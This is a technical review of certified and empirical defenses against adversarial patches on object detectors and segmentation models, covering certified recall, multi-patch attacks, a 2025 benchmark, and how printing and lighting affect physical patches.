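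The table gives results, in per cent, for one square patch covering 1% of the image. YOLOR is a one-stage detector, and Swin is a two-stage detector built on a vision transformer. The certificates include the class label and use T = 0. As in the DetectorGuard tests, the confidence threshold is set so that the defended detector finds 80% of objects in clean VOC and KITTI images and 60% in clean COCO images.

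| Images | Detector | AP, undefended | AP, defended | Certified recall, far | Certified recall, close | Certified recall, over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | YOLOR | 94.3 | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| VOC | Swin | 93.9 | 92.6 | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| COCO | YOLOR | 70.3 | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| COCO | Swin | 69.6 | 68.9 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |
| KITTI | YOLOR | 93.2 | 92.9 | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 |
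| KITTI | Swin | 89.5 | 89.4 | 68.8 | 43.7 | 10.5 |

DetectorGuard does not certify labels, so a fair comparison uses a version of ObjectSeeker that ignores them too. Ignoring labels raises ObjectSeeker's certified recall by about three points on VOC and COCO, where the detector sometimes confuses a half-hidden motorbike with a bicycle or a car with a bus. With YOLOR, this version certifies 61.9% of VOC objects against far-patches, compared with 32.7% for DetectorGuard. Against over-patches, the figures are 18.1% versus 3.0% on COCO and 10.3% versus 0.7% on KITTI.

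The last column matters most when an attacker can reach the object. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall was the same for patches placed anywhere as for over-patches. If someone can attach a panel to a vehicle, the relevant figure for the KITTI street scenes is therefore about 10%. The other 90% or so of road users have no guarantee, partly because the patch can completely cover the smaller ones.

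The far-patch results need a different explanation, since some masked copy always shows the whole object. On VOC, the detector finds 80% of objects in clean images, but only 58.9% are certified. The stricter confidence threshold for masked boxes probably explains much of the gap. The threshold also complicates the comparison between the two detectors, because the one with the looser setting certified more objects on each dataset (Swin on VOC, YOLOR on COCO).

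The figure of 82.3% on KITTI can exceed the 80% of objects that the defended detector finds without an attack because the two percentages use different definitions of success. A clean detection requires an IoU above 0.5, whereas a certificate with T = 0 requires only that a box with the right label overlap the object.

Clean AP falls by at most 1.4 points in the table. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) found a larger loss in *DISPATCH*, where they compared ObjectSeeker with their own empirical defense on INRIA-Person, a set of photographs of people. Clean AP fell from 96.3% to 88.6% with the Faster R-CNN detector and from 94.5% to 91.6% with DETR, and average recall fell by about seven points with both. The drop in recall is odd, because ObjectSeeker keeps every base box and can only add others, so at an unchanged threshold it should not miss more people. Some of the loss may therefore come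 from the choice of thresholds, which have to be tuned for each detector. Even so, a user who applies the defense to a new detector may lose more than one point. The attacked images in the same test mostly contained several patches, which the certificate does not cover.

### How much of the truck a certificate covers

With T = 0, a masked box satisfies the condition if more than 40% of its area lies inside the true box, however small the masked box is. A 20×20-pixel "truck" box on the rear bumper would be enough.

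Raising T shows how much of an object, beyond a sliver, the defense can guarantee to cover. Xiang and colleagues averaged certified recall on VOC over all values of T from 0 to 1 and obtained about 34.5% for far-patches, 25.7% for close-patches and 4.35% for over-patches. Dividing these averages by the figures for T = 0 gives the average share of a certified object that a box is sure to cover. This share is about 59% for far-patches, close to the maximum of 60%, and 55% for close-patches, but only 24% for over-patches. An attacker who puts a patch on the object can therefore still do considerable damage to a certified detection.

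A higher T does not prevent boxes that are too large. Suppose the patch makes the detector draw one "truck" box over the entire image. This base box covers every masked "truck" box, so the third step deletes them all. The operator learns that a truck is in view but not where it is. The certificate still holds, because the box covers 100% of the truck. Oversized boxes do lower AP on clean images, so a defense that always drew them could not score well in both columns.

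Xiang and colleagues suggest that T = 0 could be good enough for counting objects. That seems too optimistic, because if five trucks are parked in a row, one huge box satisfies all five certificates. For a robot steering between large obstacles, they recommend a higher T, which would rule out a box that touches only the edge of an obstacle but would still not establish where the obstacle ends.

### The stricter IoU certificate

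A second version of ObjectSeeker rules out oversized boxes. It certifies that the output contains a box with the right label and an IoU above 0.5, but only against far-patches.

ObjectSeeker now divides the masked boxes into two groups. If a box lies more than 5% of the image's width and height away from the blanked area, the mask has probably not cut off any of the object, and the box should closely match the one from the original image. ObjectSeeker prunes these boxes by IoU. It first deletes any whose IoU with a base box exceeds 0.8. It then repeatedly keeps the most confident remaining box and deletes the others whose IoU with it exceeds 0.8. Boxes near the blanked area may show only part of an object, so they go through the original IoA procedure.

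The proof again asks what could replace a good masked box. Let A be the area of the true box that the masked box misses, B the area they share, and C the area of the masked box outside the true box. Any box that deletes the masked one has an IoU above τ with it. The worst such box for the defender keeps all of C, none of A and as little of B as the threshold allows. Its IoU with the true box still exceeds

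(τB − (1 − τ)C) / (A + B + C)

If the masked box for the 300×150 truck is the right size but 10 pixels too far to the right, A and C are each 1,500 pixels and B is 43,500. With τ = 0.8, the bound is (34,800 − 300) / 46,500 ≈ 0.74, so the truck is certified for an IoU of 0.5.

The same calculation fails for a patch on the truck. The copies that hide the patch show only the front or rear third of the truck, and a box around that third has an IoU of about 0.33 before any pruning. No choice of τ can raise it to 0.5. The detector would have to infer the truck's full extent from the visible part, which ordinary detectors are not trained to do.

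With YOLOR, this version certifies 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects against far-patches, including the label, compared with 58.9% and 41.5% for the version with T = 0 and IoA. With Swin, the certified share on VOC drops much more, from 68.0% to 34.9%. Clean AP is almost the same in both versions.

For counting vehicles, the stricter IoU certificate is worth the loss. One box cannot have an IoU above 0.5 with two trucks whose true boxes do not overlap, because more than half of its area would have to lie in each. Every certified truck in a spaced-out convoy therefore gets its own box if the patch is far from all the trucks. This guarantee covers a patch at the roadside but not one on a truck.

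### 121 runs of the detector

At the default setting, ObjectSeeker runs the detector on 120 masked copies and the original image. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall rises with the number of lines, but very little beyond k = 30. More lines also leave a few more duplicates, which lower clean AP by less than half a point. If the defense must run in less than about 20 times the undefended detector's time, DetectorGuard certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker.

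The table shows times for k = 10 (41 runs), measured on VOC images using NVIDIA RTX A4000 graphics cards. The certified recall figures are for far-patches.

| Image size | Graphics cards | Time per image | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 pixels | 1 | 770.6 ms | 58.8% |
| 1,280 pixels | 8 | 117.4 ms | 58.8% |
| 640 pixels | 8 | 39.6 ms | 58.4% |

The masked copies do not depend on one another, so running the defense on eight cards makes it 6.6 times as fast. Halving the image size then triples the speed and lowers certified recall by only 0.4 points. Shrinking the images further, to 320 pixels, cuts certified recall to 41.2%, presumably because the detector starts to miss the smaller objects.

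The setup in the last row of the table processes 25 images a second, fast enough for live video from one camera, but it uses eight cards and only a third of the default number of lines. If the time grows in proportion to the number of runs, the default setting would need about 2.3 seconds per full-size image on one card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 30 metres. Xiang and colleagues propose the defense for recorded video, where delay matters less, and for selected frames in live systems. A ground station that reviews drone footage could run it as published, though a small drone could hardly carry the hardware.

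### Certified detectors since ObjectSeeker

Researchers have since attacked ObjectSeeker outside its threat model of one patch. *Object Seek-and-Hide* (2024) reports that the defense weakens considerably against several patches placed at a distance from the object. In *Adversarial Background*, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues spread a pattern over the whole scene, so that every half-image contained part of it. In simulation, the pattern lowered a small person detector's recall by 43 percentage points without a defense and by 35 with ObjectSeeker. They still call ObjectSeeker the state-of-the-art defense.

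Newer certified detectors address a different threat. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes certified defenses for object detection as still at an early stage and lists two recent methods. VerifIoU (2025) calculates the worst IoU that a single-object detector can produce under a given set of image changes. Nirala and Sarkar (2025) certified a detector for airport runways with interval bound propagation, the technique behind the first patch certificate. Their detector works on crops of 128×128 pixels, and the proof covers small changes to every pixel. An older method, median smoothing, certifies both boxes and labels against faint changes spread over the image, but it runs the detector 2,000 times per image, compared with 121 for ObjectSeeker.

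Certificates of this kind do not extend to patches. They assume a limit on either how much each pixel changes or the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. *LipSSD* offers no certificate, but its experiments show how small such changes are. Lébé and colleagues built a detector whose internal layers cannot amplify a change in their input, and attacked it on KITTI street scenes with total changes of up to 3. At that size, an attack that hides objects cut an ordinary detector's AP to 1.6%, while theirs kept an AP of 64.9%. A colour patch of only 30×30 pixels that turns black into white makes a total change of √(30 × 30 × 3), or about 52.

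Research on patch certificates has continued mainly for image classifiers. None of the newer detectors that Lébé and colleagues list has a certified recall against patches to compare with ObjectSeeker's.

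## False targets: why a guarantee against hiding does not stop invented objects

An attacker may want to hide a real truck or make the detector report one that isn't there. The certificates of DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker cover only hiding, so they don't limit how many false boxes an attacker can add.

False boxes lower precision but do not affect certified recall, and neither defense bounds precision under attack. In DetectorGuard, an extra box can only erase marks from the objectness map, so it never causes an alert. ObjectSeeker outputs every box that the detector draws on the original image, where the patch is visible. Xiang and colleagues compare the ideal defense to list decoding, in which a decoder may return several candidate messages as long as the right one is among them. Even that ideal defense, which would output a close-fitting box for every real object, would not limit the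 other boxes in its output.

### Attacks that create objects

Brown and colleagues expected a detector to report a toaster where their patch lay. *DPatch* (2018) found that such a patch did not fool Faster R-CNN, a detector that classifies about 20,000 candidate regions per image, but that a patch optimized against the detector itself did. A 40×40-pixel patch could make the detector report the patch as an object and miss everything else in the image. The small background patches in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018), too faint for a person to notice, likewise both reduced correct detections and added false ones of a chosen class, such as pedestrians.

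Researchers have tried using printed patches both to hide real objects and to make detectors report false ones. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) used a patch to hide distant objects from the detector YOLOv3. For false targets, *APRICOT* (2019) collected 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in real scenes, at varying distances and angles. Each patch was designed to make one of three detectors report an object that was not there. In the paper's example, a self-driving car mistakes a patch on the road for another car and suddenly brakes or swerves. A bystander would see the patch but not understand why the car reacted.

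Work on defenses has concentrated on hiding attacks. The main comparison in Zheng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark covers hiding attacks, and false-target attacks are left to a supplement. NutNet, the empirical defense that did best in that comparison, finds patches and covers them before the detector runs, which can work against both kinds of attack. In its designers' demonstrations, a detector without NutNet reports two patches as a person and a stop sign, but with NutNet it rarely does. NutNet has no certificate for either kind of attack.

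### Any copy or every copy

A masking defense needs a rule for how many masked copies must show a box before reporting it. Suppose a defense cuts an image into five vertical strips and makes five copies, each with a different strip blanked. A truck is in strip 4, and the attacker's patch is within strip 2.

| Blanked strip | Patch visible? | Truck visible? | Boxes under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
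| 1 | yes | yes | whatever the attacker can cause |
| 2 | no | yes | the truck |
| 3 | yes | yes | whatever the attacker can cause |
| 4 | yes | no | whatever the attacker can cause |
| 5 | yes | yes | whatever the attacker can cause |

If the defense reports every box that appears in any copy, it is sure to report the truck, because the second copy shows the truck and none of the patch. But the attacker may be able to put a false truck in a different place in each of the other four copies. One patch then produces four false trucks, or more if a copy contains several.

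Suppose instead that a box counts only if it appears in every copy that shows its location. A false truck in strip 5 fails this test because it would have to appear in the copy without the patch. On a clean image, the real truck passes because it gets a box in all four copies that show it. Under attack, the patch can remove the truck from the output by suppressing its box in just one of the three copies that show both the truck and the patch.

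The agreement rule can also miss a false truck on the patch itself, in strip 2. The attacker only has to make it appear in the four copies that the attacker can influence. Blanking strip 2 removes the false truck, but it would also remove a real truck there, so this test cannot distinguish them.

A rule between the two extremes would require a box to appear in at least q copies. Let v be the largest number of copies in which any of the patch can be visible, and let u be the number of patch-free copies in which the detector finds the real truck. The truck is safe if q ≤ u. False boxes cannot reach the output if q > v, assuming that the detector makes no false detections in the patch-free copies. Both conditions can hold only if

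u > v

This requires masks that completely hide the patch in more than half of the copies. In the example, u is 1 and v is 4. ObjectSeeker's masks can never meet the condition because each of its lines produces two copies, and the patch is visible in one of them, or partly visible in both if the line crosses it. In a square image, a square patch covering 1% of the area is at least partly visible in about 66 of the 120 copies.

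### Flags and a second check

Alerts for individual boxes would ease this conflict. A defense could report every box found in any copy of the image and flag each box that is missing from a copy where its location is visible. With ObjectSeeker's masks, a false box would be flagged if a line separated it from the patch, provided the detector did not make the same mistake without the patch. Unflagged false boxes could then appear only on the patch or very close to it, so an attacker could not use a patch in one corner of the image to fill a field with unflagged false trucks. However, the attacker could also cause flags on real trucks, so the operator would know that the list contained every certified truck but not which flagged boxes were real. Neither DetectorGuard nor ObjectSeeker offers a certificate for flags on individual boxes.

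Xiang and colleagues suggest a simpler measure against an attacker who also wants to create false boxes. An image classifier checks each reported box, and the defense removes the box if its label differs from the classifier's. They describe this as an empirical defense. The idea comes from the DetectorGuard paper, in which Xiang and Mittal propose cropping the image to each box and running a patch-resistant classifier on the crop. If the classifier labels the crop "background", the defense drops the box. Otherwise, it keeps the box with the classifier's label.

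The check should work when little or none of the patch lies inside the false box. When the patch fills most of the box, the box may remain. Xiang and Mittal consider this acceptable because the detector has correctly located the patch, and a patch has no correct label. But if the box is labeled as a truck, it still adds a false detection to a count of trucks.

The second check also gives the attacker another way to hide objects. ObjectSeeker guarantees a box on part of a certified truck before the check, but a patch on the truck may make the classifier label the crop "background". A certified classifier would fully solve this only if its certificate held for every crop the attacker could cause, because the attacker can also influence where the box's edges lie. Flagging doubtful boxes instead of deleting them would preserve the guarantee against hiding.

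### Certificates for every pixel

Certificates can limit false answers when a task has a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, so *PatchDEMUX* can bound precision as well as recall for an image's labels. Its tighter certification procedure raises certified average precision by up to about 8 points and gives the strongest guarantees against an attacker who aims only to add false labels. A detector has no comparable list, because a false box can have almost any position and size.

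Semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a label such as "road" or "car", is closer to detection but still has a fixed set of answers. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) presented the first patch certificates for this task. Its method, Demasked Smoothing, divides the image into columns as wide as the patch. The simplest version makes five copies of the image, each keeping every fifth column and blanking the rest. An inpainting model fills in the blanks in each copy, and an ordinary segmentation model labels the result. Each pixel then gets its most common label across the copies.

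A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two of the five copies. If all five copies of the clean image label a pixel "road", the patch can change at most two votes to "car", and "road" still wins three to two. Here u is 3 and v is 2, which meets the condition above. The certificate therefore prevents a patch from changing a certified pixel from "road" to "car", or from "car" to "road", even if the patch covers that pixel.

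A second version of the method provides certified attack detection. It blanks one column at a time, leaves the original labels unchanged, and raises an alert at each pixel where the labels for the blanked copies differ from the originals. The table gives results for both versions, in per cent, on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with 150 classes. Large classes, such as road and sky, fill more than a fifth of the images in which they appear.

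| | Attack detection, 1% patch | Recovery, 0.5% patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels with a certified correct label | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Certified recall, average of large classes | 57.3 | 41.3 |
| Certified recall, average of all classes | 32.6 | 13.0 |
| IoU without an attack, average of all classes | 53.1 | 24.9 |
| Correct pixels with a false alert | 20.0 | none |

Recovery more than halves the average IoU, because the segmentation model works from images that are four-fifths reconstructed. Certifying the 2,000 validation images this way took about 1.2 hours on five graphics cards, or roughly two seconds per image. When Yatsura and colleagues left the blanked columns black instead of inpainting them in a test on 200 images, the share of certified correct pixels fell from 47.1% to 18.6%. The segmentation model treated the black areas as objects.

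For a whole class, such as all cars, Yatsura and colleagues give a lower bound on recall but no useful bound on precision, because a pixel without a certificate could take any label. In the recovery test, 54% of the average image had no certified correct label, so false cars could appear in much of it. Yatsura and colleagues leave a better bound on precision to future work.

As with other voting defenses, an operator can also count the votes on a live image. If all five copies label a pixel "truck", no single patch of the stated size can have created that label. Yatsura and colleagues estimated how often such a certificate would be available under attack, but only for a patch covering 0.1% of the image. Using more copies than the standard version, they could guarantee a correct and certified label for 42.0% of ADE20K pixels.

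The guarantee against false cars covers anything the attacker puts in the patch region, including a photograph of a car. A real car that fits inside this region, shadow included, can produce exactly the same image, so the defense must miss real cars of that size on any stretch of road where the certificate rules out false ones. No choice of masks or voting rule can prevent this. A guarantee against false objects can avoid this only for objects larger than the patch, or in places the patch does not cover.

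### Patches, decoys and the cost of each error

A patch can make a detector report a tank without looking anything like one to a person, while a physical decoy looks like a tank to people as well. *To Survive, Deceive* (Hémez, 2021) describes a photograph from the D-Day deception in which four men carry what appears to be a 30-ton Sherman tank. An article in War on the Rocks describes mannequins in a Ukrainian trench south of Kharkiv that drew fire from Russian tanks.

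No patch certificate addresses decoys such as dummy tanks. A certificate compares the attacked image with the clean one, and the decoy is already part of the clean scene. If a detector reports a dummy tank, ObjectSeeker may certify that no patch can hide it. Recognizing the dummy takes other evidence, such as heat or movement.

A defender should decide how much protection against hiding to give up to avoid false targets by comparing the harm each error does. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, gives an example from air defense. Russia sends unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones, made of foam and wood, alongside armed Shaheds. A lens gives the decoys a radar signature similar to that of the Shaheds. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

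Suppose an interceptor costs $1 million and always hits, and half of the drones are decoys, as in media reports Maurin cites. A defender who shoots at everything spends $2 million per armed drone destroyed. That is worthwhile if the drone would otherwise do more than $2 million of damage and the interceptors do not run out. With Ukraine's $2,500 Sting interceptor, the cost falls to $5,000. These decoys imitate radar returns, not camera images. Maurin, who runs a company that develops decoys, proposes that deception would affect automated classifiers, but he has not observed this in combat.

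For camera-based detectors, reporting every box from any copy makes sense when a false target is easy to check, for example when an analyst reviews drone footage. It is a poor basis for firing automatically, because an attacker could use a few printed patches to use up the defender's ammunition or direct its fire at a civilian vehicle.

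## Several patches at once: a two-patch trial and the 2025 benchmark

A certificate against one patch does not cover attacks that use several, and an attacker who can print one patch can print more. Ma and colleagues describe ObjectSeeker as limited to a single patch per image, which is true of the standard version. Blanking several areas at once can extend a masking defense's proof to multiple patches, and Xiang and colleagues tried this with ObjectSeeker in a small trial.

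### ObjectSeeker with pairs of masks

ObjectSeeker's proof requires one masked copy that hides everything the attacker controls and still shows enough of the object. If there is a patch on each side of a truck, no single half-image mask can do this, but two masks together can blank everything to the left of one line and everything to the right of another. Xiang and colleagues took 40 masks (from ten vertical and ten horizontal lines), combined them in pairs, and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

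The two-patch trial used 200 VOC images and two square patches, each covering 0.5% of the image. Certified recall with YOLOR was 51.7% for far-patches, 24.6% for close-patches and 5.1% for over-patches. In the main tests, certified recall against one patch with the same total area was 58.9%, 46.7% and 18.0%. Clean AP was 94.4% with and without the defense.

Far-patches do little extra harm because a line still fits between each patch and the object. Two close-patches can sit on opposite sides of the object, so the masks that hide them are more likely to cut into it from both sides. Two over-patches can cover the front and rear of a truck, which a single over-patch leaves visible.

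A two-patch certificate requires checking every pair of positions in the threat model, and an image of 600 by 1,000 pixels has more than 10^11 pairs. Xiang and colleagues checked one pair in 2,500. An object that passed might still fail at an unchecked pair, so the three percentages are upper limits on the true certified recall for those images.

They are probably close to it, though. Whether a mask hides a patch depends only on which lines the patch crosses or lies between, so moving the patch by a few pixels usually changes nothing. With ten lines in each direction, the positions of one patch fall into a few hundred groups. Checking one example from each of the roughly 100,000 pairs of groups would restore the full guarantee.

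### How the number of masked copies grows

Forty masks give 40 × 40 = 1,600 ordered pairs and 64,000 ordered triples. Many of these produce the same image, because the order of the masks makes no difference and because blanking everything left of the third line adds nothing if another mask blanks everything left of the fifth. Some combinations blank the whole image.

Any other combination leaves a single visible rectangle. Four masks, one for each side, can produce every rectangle that the lines allow, so more masks add no new pictures. The times in the table assume the speed that Xiang and colleagues measured for 41 runs on one graphics card.

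| Masks used together | Ordered combinations | Different masked copies | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0.8 seconds |
| 2 | 1,600 | 530 | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 64,000 | 2,330 | 44 seconds |
| 4 | 2,560,000 | 4,355 | 82 seconds |

A defender who skips the duplicates therefore never needs more than 4,355 copies, however many patches there are. With the default 30 lines in each direction, the maximum is 246,015 copies, which would take more than an hour per image. Spending 10 or even 82 seconds might be reasonable for a few important frames of recorded footage, but not for live video. Even with unlimited computing time, the defense fails if no patch-free rectangle shows enough of the object.

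### Scattered elements and one large rectangle

A defender can also treat several patches as one, since a certificate against a rectangle covers any smaller patches inside it. For example, two stickers on a truck's door, each 20 pixels square and 30 pixels apart, fit inside a square 77 pixels wide. That square is just under 1% of an image of 600 by 1,000 pixels, so an ordinary certificate against one 1% patch already covers both stickers, and would also cover ten in the same square.

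This stops working when the elements are far apart. Suppose a truck is 300 pixels long and 150 high, and someone fixes a 20-pixel tuft of camouflage material near each corner. The tufts cover less than 4% of the truck and leave the rest visible, but the smallest rectangle around all four covers the entire truck. No defense can certify the truck against that rectangle, because the attacker could fill it with a picture of empty road.

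Combined masks make better use of the visible parts. For the four tufts, one mask from the left and one from the right leave most of the truck visible between them. But the clean rectangles shrink as the elements cover the vehicle more densely. If vertical stripes 10 pixels wide repeat every 50 pixels along the truck, each gap is 40 pixels wide. ObjectSeeker's default lines are 33 pixels apart, so no clean rectangle on the truck is wider than 33 pixels, and the detector would have to recognize the truck from a ninth of its length. Closer lines would widen the clean rectangles to 40 pixels at most.

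Masks shaped like the tufts or stripes would preserve much more of the truck. But the defender does not know where these elements are, and the number of possible arrangements grows enormously with the number of elements. Finding them with a trained model would be practical, but the defense would then be empirical, since an attacker might fool that model too.

### Classifiers and several patches

PatchCleanser extends to K patches by using every combination of K masks in its first round. The certificate then requires the right label under every combination of 2K masks. With 36 masks, the evaluator has to check 66,711 masked copies of each image for two patches, compared with 666 for one.

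In the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues compared two patches of 1% with one patch of 2%, using 500 random test images from each collection. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| Images | One 2% patch | Two 1% patches |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 95.6 | 89.2 |
| ImageNet | 63.2 | 45.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2 | 76.6 |

The attacker controls the same number of pixels in both columns, so the losses come from splitting the patch.

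Zhou and colleagues point out that a defense can detect two patches and raise an alert using pairs of masks, whereas recovery takes sets of four. For alerts, the classifier has to be right under every pair, which is also PatchCleanser's condition for recovering from one patch. PatchCleanser's 62.1% for one 2% patch on ImageNet is therefore also the share of images that the same classifier and masks could certify for alerts against two such patches.

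Better training may help with recovery. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trained classifiers to tolerate the masks and raised PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on traffic signs from 4.8% to 60.0% with a ResNet-50. The test covered only one patch, and it used only 2,000 of the 12,630 test images because each image required 666 classifier runs. A two-patch check would take about 100 times as many runs.

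Evaluations of voting defenses also concentrate on one patch, as do most tests of defenses that raise alerts, according to *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*. The vote count itself is easy to extend. K patches of width m can corrupt at most K(m + s − 1) bands of width s, so the leading label must be ahead by more than

2K(m + s − 1)

This makes bands very sensitive to scattered changes. In an image 224 pixels wide with 19-pixel bands, a patch only one pixel wide corrupts 19 votes. Six such patches, if they are far enough apart, can corrupt 114 of the 224 votes, which is too many to certify even a unanimous vote. A single patch would have to be 94 pixels wide to have the same effect.

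### The 2025 benchmark

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV, compares certified and empirical defenses. It covers 11 defenses, 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Eight of the attacks produced a patch for every detector and the other five produced patches for one or two, making 94 patches. They applied each patch to 1,000 photographs from INRIA-Person and COCO, producing 94,000 images. In the hiding attacks, every labelled person in a photograph wears the patch, so an image with several people contains several patches.

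The table gives the AP for detecting people, in per cent, with each of the nine empirical defenses. The first two columns of figures are averages over the detectors. The last column gives each defense's lowest result in the main comparison, which excludes the clothing patches discussed below.

| Defense | How it looks for patches | No patch | Under attack | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Compares the image with a reconstruction | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
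| PAD | Segments regions that differ from their surroundings | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Detects patches as objects | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | Looks for sharp local contrast | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adversarial YOLO | Detects patches as an extra class | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Segments patches with a trained model | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | Looks for regions of high entropy | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
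| Zmask | Looks for unusually strong activity in the network | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Uses an image-generating diffusion model | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 |

Without a defense, AP was 92.7% on clean images and 30.7% under attack. NutNet recovers most of that loss and is among the faster defenses, while PAD takes about 30 seconds per image. The last column shows that AP varies with the attack and the detector, and even NutNet's lowest AP is 55.8%. Most of the patches were designed to attack undefended detectors.

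Defenses that learn what patches look like can fail on unfamiliar ones. SAC's AP was only 4.2% against a patch designed for clothing. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own collection, which did not include that kind of patch, its AP rose to 71.3%. The same retraining raised Adversarial YOLO's AP only from 18.3% to 22.4%. Most defenses also missed patches made to look like dogs, although these were weaker attacks even without a defense. In a small test of false-target attacks in the supplement, PAD and NutNet eliminated the false people on all six detectors tested, while Adversarial YOLO often made the problem worse.

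For the adaptive attacks, Zheng and colleagues reused published attacks on SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet. Against NAPGuard and Adversarial YOLO, they trained patches to evade the defense's own patch detector. Against PAD, they made the patch resemble its surroundings. SAC was easy to bypass, and PAD held up best. DIFFender was less vulnerable than NutNet because its random steps make patches harder to optimize. Zmask and Jedi also held up fairly well, since a patch that avoids strong network activity or high entropy loses some of its effect.

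The physical test used 30 printed patches and 540 frames from an iPhone 16 Pro, taken at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from different angles and in five levels of light. The attacks weakened with distance, with AP rising from about 60% to 85%. Defenses did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on and improved in brighter light. PAD fell behind many of the other defenses because it often mistook people for patches. Defenses may therefore rank differently outdoors than they do on edited images.

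### AP under attack and certified recall

Zheng and colleagues compared the certified defenses in a separate test, using the T-SEA attack with a limited number of patches. The table gives AP in per cent for the three best empirical defenses and the two certified ones, with YOLOv3 as the detector.

| Defense | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 29.83 | 27.14 |
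| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 | 82.09 |
| NAPGuard | 87.37 | 85.23 | 83.10 |
| PAD | 86.57 | 80.24 | 81.31 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 68.91 | blank |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50 | 68.32 | blank |

Results with Faster R-CNN were similar. The certified defenses performed almost as well with two patches as with one, but Zheng and colleagues do not explain whether they combined ObjectSeeker's masks in pairs, or how they scored DetectorGuard's alerts, which replace all the boxes. They do not explicitly give a reason for the blank cells either, though they warn that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. The number of mask combinations does grow exponentially, but the number of different images they produce does not.

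The benchmark also states that ObjectSeeker needs limits on the number and size of patches. But the original paper requires the size only for certification, and the benchmark's own supplement describes the deployed defense as not needing it. The number of patches does matter, because it determines how many masks the defense has to combine.

The AP figures come from particular patches, and a better attack could lower any of them, so they do not show that NutNet offers a stronger guarantee than ObjectSeeker. Neither ObjectSeeker's 69.16% nor NutNet's 87.42% is certified, and NutNet has no certified recall. Measured and certified results can differ widely for the same defense. In the traffic-sign experiments, PatchCleanser with the retrained ResNet-50 labelled 85.7% of signs correctly under an actual attack but certified only 60.0%. The attack targeted the undefended classifier, so a stronger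 one might bring the 85.7% closer to 60.0%.

AP is also stricter than ObjectSeeker's usual certificate, because AP uses IoU and penalizes false detections, while the certificate accepts any overlap. If a patch on a person's chest leaves ObjectSeeker with one box around the head and another around the legs, the certificate can still hold, but AP counts a missed person and two false detections. This probably explains part of ObjectSeeker's lower score.

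NutNet or NAPGuard is the better choice against patches like those in the benchmark. ObjectSeeker has the advantage against an attacker who studies the defense and stays within its threat model. A defender might also combine the two approaches by using NutNet to clean each masked copy before detection. ObjectSeeker's proof would still hold because it requires no assumptions about the detector. The evaluator would have to measure certified recall again, since NutNet might treat the edge of a mask as a patch.

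## Printed patches: when a physical pattern stays inside the certified region

Patch certificates are proofs about pixels, but an attacker works with paper, paint or cloth in front of a camera. The proofs assume the attacker can set every pixel in the patch to any value, which no printer can do, so they may be too cautious. They also assume that every pixel outside the patch stays the same. A camera can change those pixels when it blurs, adjusts and compresses the picture, so a proof may not apply to a real photograph.

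### What printing and lighting do to a patch

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared three digital patches with their printed versions and found that 99.34% of the pixels differed on average, counting even the slightest difference. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured the size of one printer's colour errors by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The median error was 14.4 on a standard scale of perceived colour difference, where about 1 is just noticeable. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than the requested ones.

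Limiting a pattern to the duller colours a printer can reproduce did not reliably weaken the attack. In a simulated city, Shrestha and colleagues put 2-metre-square decals on vehicle roofs and viewed them from the air. One design could use the full digital colour range, and the other only colours that the printer had reproduced. All 17 other recorded settings were the same, and they produced each design three times. DeepLabv3, a model that labels every pixel, missed 77.5% of the vehicles it had previously found when they carried the printable decals, compared with 65.5% for the unrestricted ones. CLIPSeg, which searches for whatever a text prompt describes, missed 43.4% with the printable decals and 55.3% with the unrestricted ones. Both designs had little effect on four object detectors, raising the failure rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over an unoptimized decal of the same size.

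Lighting also affects how well a printed patch works. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) photographed a printed patch in an indoor scene under a coloured lamp, then used a small neural network to imitate the lamp's effect digitally, matching the colours as closely as possible. The detector YOLOv3 reached a mean AP of 0.40 on the real scene and 0.14 on the imitation, so the attack was much stronger digitally. The printed patch also stopped working when bright light washed out the image, while the digital one remained effective at every brightness. The patch failed when turned more than about 20° around one axis, but tolerated 40° around the other two.

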